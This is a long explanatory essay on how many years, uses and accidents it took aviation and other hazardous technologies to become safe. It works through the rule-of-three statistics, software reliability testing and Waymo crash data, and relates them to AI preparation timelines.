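# How long hazardous technologies took to become safe, and what that suggests for transformative AI

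## The question and the three ways of measuring the time

Commercial flying, nuclear power, medicines and large structures such as bridges all killed people in ordinary use, and took decades to become as safe as regulators and the public now expect. Flying is the clearest example. Arnold Barnett, a professor at MIT's Sloan School of Management, estimated that a passenger's chance of dying on a commercial flight was one in 350,000 in 1968–1977 and one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022, about 39 times lower (MIT News, *Study: Flying keeps getting safer*). By then, jet airliners had been carrying passengers for about sixty years.

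Some forecasters think that artificial intelligence will remake society within a few years. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) predicted that a system good enough for a company to dismiss all its human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), on the blog Windows on Theory, the computer scientist Boaz Barak wrote that aviation took fifty years to cut its fatality rate roughly a hundredfold, and that AI does not have fifty years. Whether the comparison is fair depends on what we mean by how long a technology took to become safe, and on which event marks the end of the time available for AI.

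The second point is less clear. Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, gave the usual definition of transformative AI in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016): AI that brings on a transition at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Three years later his colleague Luke Muehlhauser acknowledged in *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"* (2019) that most people who came across the definition misunderstood it. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) makes the sharper criticism that it is far from obvious what change "comparable" to the industrial revolution would look like. The industrial revolution took most of a century, so even a careful observer might struggle to name the year in which AI became transformative.

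The preparation window is the time left for safety work before transformative AI arrives. Transformative AI has no sharp arrival date, so forecasters usually date more precise milestones, and their milestones differ. Lifland and colleagues forecast the arrival of an automated researcher. A panel surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute forecasts "artificial general intelligence", meaning AI that outdoes professionals in the top tenth across non-physical work at no more than five times the human cost. The panel's median answer is 2050, according to Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) that people who argue over timelines are often talking about different things. Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that OpenAI's and Google's own data on AI at work fall far short of the fast forecasts.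 A gap between 2027 and 2050 is therefore partly due to different definitions and partly due to disagreement about the evidence.

Aviation, nuclear power, medicines and large structures are useful for the comparison because all four did serious harm in use, all four became much safer, and people recorded enough of the failures to measure the change. The choice is open to dispute because it leaves out technologies that people gave up on, such as the hydrogen passenger airship, and so probably makes the history look better than it was.

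### Accidents, exposure and rates

An accident is a failure of some stated severity, and the accident count is the number of such failures up to a given date. The British government's guidance, *Definition of Aircraft Accident and Serious Incident* (2004), counts a death or serious injury as an accident if it happens between the first person boarding a crewed flight and the last one leaving. Many statisticians prefer to count "hull losses", in which the aircraft is totally lost. According to Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026), the world's commercial jets have had 2,219 accidents since 1959, of which 1,047 were hull losses and 645 were fatal. The number of accidents it took to make jets safe can therefore differ more than threefold depending on the severity chosen, even if everyone agrees on when jets became safe.

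The number of accidents also depends on which aircraft and crashes are included. For 2025, IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counted eight fatal accidents. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation, counted four, according to Human Progress' *Global airline safety improved as accident rates fell in 2025*. Boeing listed three. IATA includes turboprops, while Boeing includes only jets above 60,000 pounds. Boeing also left out the crash of an Air India 787 at Ahmedabad, which killed 241 people on board, because an ICAO study group had classed it as "unknown or undetermined" when the list went to print.

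Exposure is the amount of use in which an accident could have happened, and the accident rate is the number of accidents divided by exposure. IATA counted 51 accidents in about 38.7 million flights, a rate of 1.32 per million flights. Calendar time is the number of years since a technology entered use, regardless of how much people use it.

These quantities can move in opposite directions within a single year. Between 2024 and 2025, IATA's accident rate fell from 1.42 to 1.32 per million flights and its accident count fell from 54 to 51. Fatal accidents rose from seven to eight, and deaths rose from 244 to 394, mostly because of two crashes, as newmobility.news reported in *IATA Safety Report 2025* (2026). A change over one year is weak evidence of a trend. Barnett, whose earlier work MIT News described in *Study: Commercial air travel is safer than ever*, prefers to look at a decade at a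 time because yearly deaths vary so much, with 12 people killed in air travel in 2017 and 473 in 2018. Airbus's *Fatal Accidents* recommends judging trends by rates rather than yearly counts, because the number of flights also changes.

### One invented technology, measured three ways

An invented case shows how much the measures can differ. Suppose a new kind of vehicle enters public service. Each decade, its use quadruples and its accident rate halves, which is about the pace Barnett found for the risk of dying on a flight.

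| Decade in service | Uses in the decade (millions) | Accidents per million uses | Accidents in the decade | All uses so far (millions) | All accidents so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 64 | 64 | 1 | 64 |
| 2 | 4 | 32 | 128 | 5 | 192 |
| 3 | 16 | 16 | 256 | 21 | 448 |
| 4 | 64 | 8 | 512 | 85 | 960 |
| 5 | 256 | 4 | 1,024 | 341 | 1,984 |

Suppose regulators accept 8 accidents per million uses. The vehicle reaches that rate in its fourth decade, so the time it took can be given as 40 years, 85 million uses, or 960 accidents. By year 20, half of the calendar time has passed, but only a fifth of the accidents and a seventeenth of the uses have occurred. Because use doubles steadily, about half of it falls in the last five years, so "decades of experience" with a growing technology is mostly recent experience.

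The vehicle also has more accidents even as it becomes safer. In its fourth decade, each trip is eight times safer than in the first, but there are eight times as many accidents. The number of accidents is the accident rate times the exposure, so it rises whenever use grows faster than the rate falls. With use quadrupling every decade, the rate would have to fall by three-quarters per decade to keep the number of accidents constant.

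In 1992 Earl Weener, a chief engineer at Boeing, projected in *Action Must Be Taken to Further Reduce the Current Accident Rate* that growth in traffic could bring five more accidents a year by 2005, even if the accident rate kept drifting down. He added that the public would take the rising number as a sign that safety was getting worse, regardless of the rate. More recently, however, the number of accidents has fallen. Between 2006–2015 and 2016–2025, Boeing's accident rate fell by 35% while departures grew by 22%, so accidents fell by about a fifth (0.65 × 1.22 = 0.79).

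Nobody could tell from the table what brought the invented vehicle's accident rate down. The rate halves every ten years, but it also halves each time total use roughly quadruples and each time total accidents roughly double. A learning curve is a formula or graph that relates the accident rate to accumulated experience. Here one could draw a good curve with years, total use or total accidents on the horizontal axis, because all three grow together.

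The three measures give different forecasts only for a technology whose use grows at a different speed. Suppose a second vehicle's use doubles every year. If vehicles become safer as years pass, perhaps because engineers need time to investigate, redesign and replace old stock, an eightfold fall in the rate still takes thirty years. If vehicles become safer through use, the same fall takes six. If people learn mainly from accidents, a lucky stretch without any would leave the underlying risk about where it was, however many trips people made. For AI, the difference between six years and thirty could determine whether safety comes within the preparation window or long after it has closed.

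### Where to start and where to stop

Measuring calendar time requires a start date and an end date, and neither is obvious. For flying, we could start counting in 1903 with the Wright brothers' aeroplane, in 1914 with the first scheduled passenger service, or in 1926, when the United States passed its first federal law on air safety. Boeing's record starts in 1959 because it covers only jets. Each choice suits a different purpose. Starting at the invention includes years when hardly anyone was at risk but engineers could already learn. Starting at the first public service counts from when the public was first exposed to the risk, and starting at the first regulation counts from when someone outside the industry could insist on changes.

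As for the last day, there are three common candidates: the rate meets a fixed target, it has fallen by a stated factor, or it stops falling. Suppose that an engineer invented the vehicle in the table fifteen years before it entered service, and that the first law to regulate it came ten years after. Counting to the end of the decade in which the rate reaches the mark, the possible answers are these:

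| Clock starts at | Years until the rate is a quarter of its first level | Years until the rate is below 10 per million | Years until the rate stops falling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | 45 | 55 | more than 65 |
| First public service | 30 | 40 | more than 50 |
| First regulation | 20 | 30 | more than 40 |

The same accident record thus supports answers of "20 years", "55 years" and "it hasn't happened yet". An advocate can make the history look quick or slow by choosing how to measure the time, without changing the data.

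Each way of choosing the end date has a weakness. If the test is improvement by a stated factor, a technology that was very dangerous in its first years can improve tenfold and still be dangerous. A fixed target is usually based on present standards, and people in the past may have accepted much higher risk. Barnett noted in 2020 that flying in the higher-risk countries was about as dangerous as it had been in the safest countries 40 to 50 years before, so a rate once considered good was later considered poor. The end date therefore also depends on the country. In 2018–2022, deaths per boarding in the group of countries with the worst records were still 36.5 times those in the best group.

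The point at which the rate stops falling is hard to identify because a plateau can be temporary, though this measure sounds the most objective of the three. When Weener wrote in 1992, the hull-loss rate of the world's jets had hovered around 1.5 per million flights for fifteen years, and a reader could reasonably have concluded that jets had reached their natural level of safety in the mid-1970s. But Boeing's hull-loss rate has fallen since then, by 58% between the last two decades alone. The plateau also depended on the measure. Annual deaths stayed near 600 while the number of flights grew, so deaths per flight were still falling. Barnett has said that one might expect some irreducible level of risk, but he found the chance of dying still dropping by about 7% a year.

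Combining the other two end points avoids the false plateau. Under this definition, a technology's safety is mature when its accident rate has fallen far below its early level and meets the standard that regulators and users now expect. Deciding what counts as "far below" still takes judgement, and the standard will keep changing. But this definition gives a date when flying's safety matured, which is not possible if maturity means that the accident rate has stopped falling.

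### What each industry counts

Exposure should be measured in the unit that best tracks the danger. For aviation, flights are a better unit than hours. Weener showed that two-thirds of hull losses happened during take-off, initial climb, final approach and landing, which together take up six minutes of a typical 100-minute flight. A long flight is therefore only a little more dangerous than a short one. *Boeing Annual Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* uses departures because accidents correlate more strongly with them than with hours flown. Barnett counts passenger boardings instead, because he wants to estimate a traveller's odds of dying on a flight.

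The choice of measure can make a technology appear to become safer when it hasn't. Flights averaged about one and a half hours in 1992, based on Weener's totals, and almost two and a half hours in 2025, based on Boeing's. If the risk of each flight had stayed the same over those years, the rate per hour would still have dropped by more than a third because flights got longer.

The other three industries have no equivalent of a flight, so each needs its own unit. A nuclear reactor is hazardous all the time, because its fuel gives off heat even after the operators shut the reactor down, so engineers count reactor-years. A reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year. The accident they fear most is a core melt, in which the fuel overheats and melts. Medicines endanger the person who takes them, so the natural unit is the patient treated, though a patient who takes tablets for thirty years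 has far more exposure than one who takes them for a week. A bridge or building can fail in a storm at any hour, whether or not anyone is using it, so its unit is the structure-year, which is one structure standing for one year.

These units do not convert into one another, so comparing rates across them is misleading. If 400 reactors suffered one core melt per 10,000 reactor-years, the world would see one every 25 years on average. If jets crashed once per million departures, the 33 million departures that Boeing recorded for 2025 would mean 33 crashes a year. The reactors' rate looks a hundred times worse but produces about 800 times fewer accidents, although a core melt and a crash do very different amounts of damage. Comparisons between industries are more reliable when they use the factor by which each rate fell and the number of years and accidents during the decline.

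## How much operation it takes to show that something is safe

People have to infer a technology's accident rate from counts of accidents, which takes a great deal of operation when accidents are rare. A technology can therefore be safe for years before anyone can show that it is.

### The rule of three

Suppose accidents happen independently at a steady rate r per flight or per reactor-year. Over an exposure T, we should expect rT accidents. The Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of rare, independent events, gives the probability of exactly k accidents as e^(−rT) × (rT)^k / k!. The probability of no accidents is therefore e^(−rT). An aircraft that crashes on average once per million flights has a 37% chance (e^(−1)) of completing a million flights without a crash, so a clean record of that length is weak evidence that the crash rate is lower.

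A record without failures lets us set an upper limit on the failure rate r. We look for the rate at which such a record would be surprising, which statisticians usually take to mean a probability of 5%. The probability of no failures in T units of exposure is e^(−rT), which equals 0.05 when rT = ln 20, or about 3. So after T units of exposure without a failure, the rate is below 3/T with 95% confidence. This is called the rule of three. "95% confidence" means that if the true rate were 3/T or higher, a record without failures would occur at most 5% of the time. The probability that the technology is safe also depends on what we had reason to believe beforehand, so it isn't necessarily 95%.

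If a few failures have occurred, the same reasoning gives a range. The top of the range is the rate at which so few failures would happen only 5% of the time, and the bottom is the rate at which so many would happen only 5% of the time. Here are the results for 30 million flights:

| Fatal accidents in 30 million flights | Best estimate per 10 million flights | Range per 10 million flights | Flights needed, with that many accidents, to show a rate below 1 in 10 million |
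|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 to 1.0 | 30 million |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.02 to 1.6 | 47 million |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.3 to 2.6 | 78 million |
| 10 | 3.3 | 1.8 to 5.7 | 170 million |

Boeing counted three fatal accidents in about 33 million departures of the world's large jets in 2025. This gives a best estimate of 0.9 per 10 million departures, with an uncertainty range of 0.25 to 2.3. A year of their flights is too little to establish that the fatal accident rate is below one per 10 million departures.

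### How many years that takes

By the same rule, showing that a failure rate is below r takes 3/r units of exposure without a failure. How many years that takes depends on how widely people use the technology. The small-scale cases below and the figure of a million patients a year are hypothetical.

| Claim | Exposure needed without a failure | Time at small scale | Time at large scale |
|---|---|---|---|
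| Fewer than 1 fatal accident in 10 million flights | 30 million flights | 205 years (100 aircraft, each making four flights a day) | 11 months (all large commercial jets) |
| Fewer than 1 core melt in 100,000 reactor-years | 300,000 reactor-years | 30,000 years (10 reactors of one design) | nearly 700 years (about 440 reactors) |
| A side effect in fewer than 1 in 10,000 patients | 30,000 patients | 10 years (trials enrolling 3,000 patients a year) | 11 days (1 million new patients a year) |

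Airlines can show a very low rate for flying as a whole, but a manufacturer cannot do so for a new type of aircraft in its first years. For reactors, even the entire world fleet is not enough, and the 300,000 reactor-years are a minimum because core melts have already happened. The figure of 11 days for medicines is optimistic, since it holds only if the side effect appears at once, someone records it, and patients don't get the same complaint for other reasons. Trials before sale usually enrol far fewer than 30,000 people.

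Wide use shortens the time it takes to show that a product is safe, but it also exposes more people to harm if the product is unsafe.

### Software that must almost never fail

Showing that aircraft control computers are safe would take far more operation. Critical systems on airliners must usually have less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a one-in-ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years from any one critical system, and an aircraft has many. By the rule of three, showing that a computer meets the requirement would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years of running one computer.

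In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test a system allowed only one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. Testers would wait an average of 1.14 million years for the first failure on one computer, or 114 years with 10,000 computers running at once. To reliably distinguish such a system from one that fails ten times as often, they would need to see three failures, which would take 342 years on 10,000 computers.

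Fixing each fault as it appears and projecting the improvement forward can still require an impractical amount of testing. Butler and Finelli applied this method to data from an earlier experiment on six programs. In the first program, the chance of failing on a given input fell from 98% after one bug was removed to 0.08% after six. If that trend continued, programmers would need to remove 23 bugs to reach the required reliability, and finding the last one alone would take 340,000 years of testing. For the six programs, the estimates ranged from 50,000 to 680,000 years.

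The bugs that cause the most failures tend to show up first, and the remaining ones cause failures less and less often, so further testing brings smaller gains in reliability. In Littlewood and Strigini's example, a military-style command and control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the average time between failures grew less than fourfold. They also cite data on some large systems where about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

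Someone who knows nothing about a program except that it has run for a time t without failing should give it even odds of running for another t without failing. To give it even odds of running for a billion hours without failing, this person would first have to watch it do so for a billion hours.

Faster testing solves part of the problem. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system would need only 1.3 years of testing if it receives one input a day and testers can check each input in a tenth of a second. Flight controls take ten or more inputs a second, so their testing can't be sped up this way. Today a company could run a million simulated copies in parallel, which would shrink the 114 years to about 14 months. But the result would depend on how well the simulator reproduces the situations that cause failures in service. Littlewood and Strigini warn that tests predict performance in use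 only when the test cases are statistically representative of it.

Engineers get very low failure rates from ordinary hardware by adding backups, since two parts that fail independently will rarely fail together. Backups work less well for software. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, which Butler and Finelli describe, 27 versions of the same program each processed a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than independent programs would have, because some inputs are hard and different programmers get them wrong.

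### Driverless cars

Testing driverless cars could still take years, even though road deaths are common enough to make it look more hopeful. In 2013, 1.09 people died per 100 million miles driven in the United States. Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report, that driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their rate was no higher. The figure again follows from the rule of three (3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million). A fleet of 100 cars, larger than any they knew of, would take 12.5 years to cover that distance if it drove day and night at 25 miles per hour.

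Real cars will sometimes kill people, which makes the comparison much harder. If driverless cars were 20% safer than human drivers, testers would need about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing it with 95% confidence. The same fleet would take about 500 years to drive that far. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers "cannot simply drive their way to safety".

Driverless fleets have since grown far beyond the size assumed in those estimates. Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has about 4,000 cars, which had driven more than 220 million miles without a human driver by the end of March 2026, according to Waymo (2026), and 271 million by the end of June. At 50 million miles a quarter, driving 275 million miles takes about 16 months, but driving 11 billion would still take 55 years.

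Waymo's total of 271 million miles is just short of the RAND minimum. Human drivers at the 2013 average would have caused about three deaths over that distance. Even with no deaths, Waymo's record would not quite be enough to show that its death rate was no higher than theirs. Waymo does not yet have enough miles to report fatal crashes separately, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*.

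The evidence is much stronger for serious injuries. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes causing a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance, or 55 fewer crashes. That implies about 3 crashes instead of an expected 58. The range for 3 observed events is 0.8 to 7.8, so Waymo's true rate is probably between 1% and 13% of the human rate. Luck does not explain a gap that large, so if the claim is wrong, the most likely error is in the 58 expected crashes, which Waymo had to estimate.

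Waymo estimates the crash rate of human drivers from police reports and adds a 32% correction to the injury crashes because drivers don't report all of them. Its researchers published results in *Traffic Injury Prevention* based on 56.7 million miles. According to Waymo's summary, its cars had 92% fewer crashes with injured pedestrians and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections than human drivers.

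In 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), the research body of American car insurers, compared Waymo with human drivers over about 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Its injury crash rate was 81% lower, close to the company's own figure of 82%. Most of the work was deciding which crashes to count. Companies must report even trivial contact to the government, and the IIHS researchers judged that a person would normally report only 22% of 736 reported crashes involving automated vehicles to the police, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*. The results also varied by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix, 35%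 below it in San Francisco and 4% above it in Austin, though the Austin sample was small.

Some critics object to the comparison with the average human driver, who may be drunk, distracted or in an old car. Part of the difference may therefore come from automatic emergency braking, which an ordinary new car could also have, as Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reported. This objection seems fair. The data support the claim that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than the average driver on the city streets where they operate. They don't show how the cars compare with an attentive driver in a new car, or how they would do on roads they have not yet driven.

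### When the system changes

All these calculations assume a constant rate, so they apply only while the system and its conditions stay the same. Suppose a driverless car company replaced its software every three months, and its cars drove 50 million miles in that time. Only those miles would be evidence about the current version. If nobody had died in them, the rule of three would give an upper limit of 6 deaths per 100 million miles, which is more than five times the human rate.

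Littlewood and Strigini note that fixing a software fault may introduce a new one, and that there is no limit to how much harm a bad fix can do. They could see no way to become confident in a fix except to run the software for a long time afterwards. In some large programs, reliability eventually levelled off because a further fix was as likely to do harm as good. Moving software to new surroundings can also change its reliability, since the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another.

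But starting again from zero would be too pessimistic if the new version closely resembles the old one. Suppose engineers modify an aircraft that has a well-established rate of one accident in 10 million flights. They think there is a 90% chance that the new version is just as safe and a 10% chance that it is ten times worse. The expected rate is now 1.9 accidents in 10 million flights (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10), nearly double the old rate. After 3 million flights without an accident, the chance that the new version is ten times worse falls below 1%. Establishing the old rate from scratch would take ten times as many flights. A version only twice as bad would take much longer to detect, although it would also do less damage.

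The example depends on being able to justify the 90%. That is easier for a modified wing than for AI models, which developers replace often and whose behaviour can change in unintended ways.

### What other evidence can add

Engineers usually know something about a system's safety before it operates. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), by a contributor to a system safety mailing list whose colleagues had reworked the RAND calculation, argues that nobody would build a driverless car without extensive precautions, so the useful question is how much driving adds to the confidence those precautions already justify. The answer was still not very encouraging, because strong claims remain hard to prove and confidence after safe operation depends heavily on how much there was before it.

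A good track record provides only limited evidence that a product is extremely safe. If a development method has produced n safe products in n attempts, and we knew nothing about it beforehand, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that the next product will also be safe at (n+1)/(n+2). After ten successes, this is 11/12, which leaves a one-in-twelve chance of a bad product, far too high to support a claimed failure rate of one in a billion.

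Understanding why things fail can reduce the operation needed to show that they are safe, especially for physical structures. An engineer who knows that a beam fails under too much load can test it at several times the normal load and learn in an afternoon what decades of ordinary use would not reveal. Designers can also change one weak part at a time and test that part separately. Both methods work because small changes in load usually have small effects. Software, however, often fails on particular combinations of inputs, so it may have no equivalent of a heavier load. Mathematical proof can rule out some faults, but it applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may leave out something important.

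Minor failures are another source of evidence, because there are more of them. By Kalra and Paddock's figures, Americans reported 77 injuries per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show a rate that low, compared with 275 million for deaths. Bishop (2016) replied to the RAND report in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, suggesting that crashes of every kind be counted. He reasoned that seat belts and air bags would still stop most crashes from becoming fatal, and that 100 cars could cover the necessary million miles in a year.

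His argument holds only if the proportion of crashes that are serious stays about the same when the driver changes. Waymo's figures suggest that it doesn't. Waymo had 82% fewer injury crashes, or 841 fewer, which implies about 185 where human drivers would have had about 1,026. Human drivers would therefore have had one serious crash for every 18 injury crashes, compared with one for every 60 or so for Waymo. Judging by minor crashes would have understated the improvement. Minor failures are good evidence about major ones only when both have the same causes. Another system might avoid small bumps but occasionally do something catastrophic that a person never would, and judging by its minor crashes would then overstate the improvement.

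The remaining option is to design the system so that no single component needs such a low failure rate. British nuclear guidance, which Littlewood and Strigini cite, did not let anyone assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, however good it seemed. Designers who needed a lower rate had to add separate safety mechanisms. Supporting a claim of one failure in 10,000 demands takes about 30,000 realistic tests without a failure, which a laboratory can do.

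## Aviation: a steady fall in risk as flying grew

Jet airliners have made about a billion flights, so aviation is the only one of the four technologies whose accident rate we can measure mostly by counting accidents. Figures from before the jet age are rougher because few people flew.

### Before the jets

The first person to die in a powered aeroplane was Thomas Selfridge, an army lieutenant. He was Orville Wright's passenger when they crashed near Washington in 1908, less than five years after the Wright brothers' first flight. The first scheduled airline opened in Florida in January 1914 and flew about 1,200 passengers across Tampa Bay, usually one at a time, before closing a few months later. None of them died, which by the rule of three shows only that the risk of death was below about 1 in 400 per trip.

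The US Post Office flew its own mail from 1918 to 1927, and more than 30 of its roughly 200 pilots died in crashes. Congress passed the first federal law on air safety in 1926, partly because the airlines wanted it, and the government began to license pilots and inspect aircraft.

American airlines had 24 fatal accidents in 1929, about one for every million miles they flew. Airliners then cruised at roughly 100 miles an hour, so that was about one per 10,000 flying hours. For 2001–2017, the Flight Safety Foundation's *NTSB Data Show Significant Drop in Accident Rates* (2020) reports one per 16.3 million hours for American airlines, a rate about 1,600 times lower. This seems to leave out four of the period's 23 fatal accidents, presumably the four airliners hijacked on 11 September 2001. Including them would make the rate one per 13.5 million hours. The 1929 figure is from a single bad year,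 but the fall would still be large even if that figure were badly wrong.

In 1950, airlines outside the Soviet Union and China carried about 31 million passengers, and about 550 of them died, or 1 in 56,000. Barnett estimates that the risk in 1968–1977 was 1 in 350,000, about a sixth as high, which implies that it fell by about 8% a year in between.

### The jet age

Risk fell much faster in the first decade of jets. Werfelman, in *80 Years of Aviation Safety*, cites Boeing's figures of more than 35 fatal accidents per million departures in 1959 and fewer than five in 1969. That is at least a sevenfold fall in ten years, or about 18% a year. At that pace, a tenfold fall takes 12 years.

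The starting figure is uncertain, however, because there were few jets in 1959. If they made 100,000 flights that year, a rate of 35 accidents per million flights would mean three or four accidents, and the true rate could have been from about 10 to 90 per million. Part of the early danger came from teaching pilots to fly jets. Boeing counts 42 fatal accidents since 1959 on training, test, positioning and similar flights, but none in the last ten years. Crews used to practise engine failures in real aircraft and now mostly practise them in simulators.

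After 1969 the fatal accident rate fell more slowly and steadily. Boeing's regional figures imply about 285 million departures in 2016–2025, so the 31 fatal accidents in that period give a rate of 0.11 per million departures. This was 60% lower than in the previous decade, which implies a rate of about 0.27 in 2006–2015. The fall from 5 per million in 1969 to 0.27 around 2011 averages about 7% a year. On these figures, jets took about 15 years to become ten times safer and more than 30 years to do so again, which together match the fifty years Barak cites for a hundredfold fall.

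Some of the improvement came from replacing old designs. The types in Boeing's list that airlines have since retired, such as the 707 and the DC-8, had 5.65 hull losses per million departures, compared with 0.17 for the Airbus A320 family, excluding its newest version. Airbus reports that its fourth generation of jets, in which computers stop pilots from pushing the aircraft beyond safe limits, had 0.04 fatal accidents per million flights over ten years, about a third of the rate for the third generation. Airbus sells these aircraft, and its comparison probably overstates the benefit of the design somewhat because richer airlines with better training tend to buy the newest models. An airliner often flies for 20 to 30 years, so even a large improvement in design takes decades to reach most passengers.

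### The accidents behind today's rate

Boeing's jets have had 645 fatal accidents in 998 million departures and 1,969 million flying hours. Of those, 614 happened before 2016, so it took roughly that many to reach the present rate. Fatal accidents roughly halved from 2006–2015 to the following decade, which means about 60 happened in 2006–2015 and about 550 before 2006. About 85% of the fatal accidents therefore happened in the first half of the flights.

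In recent decades the jets' accident rate has fallen faster than traffic has grown, so the number of accidents has fallen, whereas accidents with the invented vehicle in the first section doubled every decade. The flying hours are concentrated in much more recent years than the accidents, and all the hours since 1959 equal only 25 years of flying at the 2025 pace.

The 645 accidents exclude propeller aircraft and jets made in the Soviet Union or China. Paul Hayes, director of safety and insurance at the aviation data company Cirium, has a wider count that covers airline accidents that killed passengers. He gives an average of 3.6 a year in 2020–2024, 8.6 in the 2010s and 14.7 in the 2000s, and says 20 to 30 a year was typical before that. If that range held from 1950 to 1999, airlines have had between 1,250 and 1,750 such accidents since 1950.

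### The risk per boarding

Barnett and Jan Reig Torra, a former graduate student at MIT, published the most useful long-run estimates in *Airline safety: Still getting better?* (2024). They divided the number of passengers killed in each period by the number who boarded, and counted deliberate attacks as well as accidents. MIT News gives their figures, from which the last two columns here follow:

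| Period | Deaths per boarding | Times safer than the period before | Average fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 1 in 350,000 | | |
| 1978–1987 | 1 in 750,000 | 2.1 | 7% |
| 1988–1997 | 1 in 1.3 million | 1.7 | 5% |
| 1998–2007 | 1 in 2.7 million | 2.1 | 7% |
| 2008–2017 | 1 in 7.9 million | 2.9 | 10% |
| 2018–2022 | 1 in 13.7 million | 1.7 | 7% |

If the risk falls by 7% a year, it is 0.93^n of its original level after n years. It reaches a tenth of that level after ln 10 / (−ln 0.93), or about 32, years.

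For decades, Barnett instead measured risk per flight, which weights each crash by the share of passengers who died. *Airline Safety*, a set of his slides, explains why he switched to risk per boarding. Between 2008 and 2017, aircraft that had deaths on board carried 62 passengers on average, while the average flight carried 102. Small aircraft crash more often, so the risk per flight overstates the risk to the typical passenger. In the richest countries, the risk was 1 in 21.6 million per flight and 1 in 28.8 million per boarding.

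Counting deaths also has a drawback. A full Boeing 737 that hits a mountain adds three times as many deaths as one that is a third full, though both crashes reflect equally badly on safety. Barnett calls statistical tests based on numbers of deaths "all but useless" because a few large crashes dominate the totals. In 2018–2022, for instance, 123 of the 153 passengers who died in the two safest groups of countries were on one China Eastern flight. Without that crash, the risk in those countries would look five times lower. Comparisons between groups of countries also need some caution, since Barnett moved China and Eastern Europe into the safest group after seeing how well they had done.

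The study counted deaths from Covid-19 caught on aircraft separately. Barnett and Reig Torra estimated about 4,760 such deaths worldwide between March 2020 and December 2022, mostly among people who had caught the disease from passengers. Hayes's averages imply that about 700 passengers died in crashes from 2020 to 2024. An industry can get much better at preventing the harm it measures while a new kind of harm that doesn't count as an accident does far more damage.

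### How the answer changes with the measure

The time it takes for flying to become ten times safer depends a lot on which record one uses:

| Record | Measure | Fall | Years for a tenfold fall at that pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| American airlines, 1929 to 2001–2017 | Fatal accidents per mile | about 7,000 times | 21 |
| American airlines, 1929 to 2001–2017 | Fatal accidents per flying hour | about 1,600 times | 25 |
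| World jets, 1959 to 1969 | Fatal accidents per departure | at least 7 times | 12 |
| World jets, 2006–2015 to 2016–2025 | Fatal accidents per departure | 2.5 times | 25 |
| World airlines, 1968–1977 to 2018–2022 | Deaths per boarding | 39 times | 30 to 32 |
| World airlines, 1990s to 2020–2024 | Deaths per passenger, accidents only | 15 times | 23 |
| World airlines, 2012–2016 to 2021–2025 | Fatal accidents per flight | 1.6 times | 44 |

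The fall in risk looks largest when measured by distance, because aircraft became faster and flights became longer. Risk per mile fell by a factor more than four times as large as risk per hour did, because jets cover more than 400 miles in the time a 1929 airliner took to cover 100. Since most of the danger is in taking off and landing, much of the improvement per mile comes from longer flights.

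The slowest estimated fall in risk comes from IATA, which reports one fatal accident per 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 and one per 5.6 million in 2021–2025. IATA's count includes turboprops, which had about four times as many accidents per flight as jets in 2025. The later period had only about 30 fatal accidents, so luck could have shifted the estimate by many years.

Hayes's rate of one death per 27 million passengers in 2020–2024 is half Barnett and Reig Torra's rate for 2018–2022. Most of the gap probably comes from the different years and from Barnett and Reig Torra's decision to count attacks. Their period includes 2018 and 2019, when two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people.

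According to the Flight Safety Foundation, American airlines' fatal accident rate per flight hour fell fivefold between 1983–2000 and 2001–2017, but their rate for all accidents fell by only 28%. Many of the remaining accidents are injuries from turbulence, which better engines or navigation do little to prevent. IATA thinks its worldwide figures understate the progress because inflation keeps adding less severe accidents to the total. It counts damage to an aircraft as an accident if it exceeds $1 million or 10% of the aircraft's value, whichever is lower, and it has not raised the $1 million threshold since 2005.

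The starting date makes as much difference as the measure. Interpolating between the periods in Barnett and Reig Torra's series gives a risk per boarding of 1 in a million in about 1988 and 1 in 10 million in about 2016.

| Clock starts at | Years to 1 in 1 million | Years to 1 in 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| First powered flight, 1903 | 85 | 113 |
| First scheduled airline, 1914 | 74 | 102 |
| First American air safety law, 1926 | 62 | 90 |
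| First year of Boeing's jet record, 1959 | 29 | 57 |

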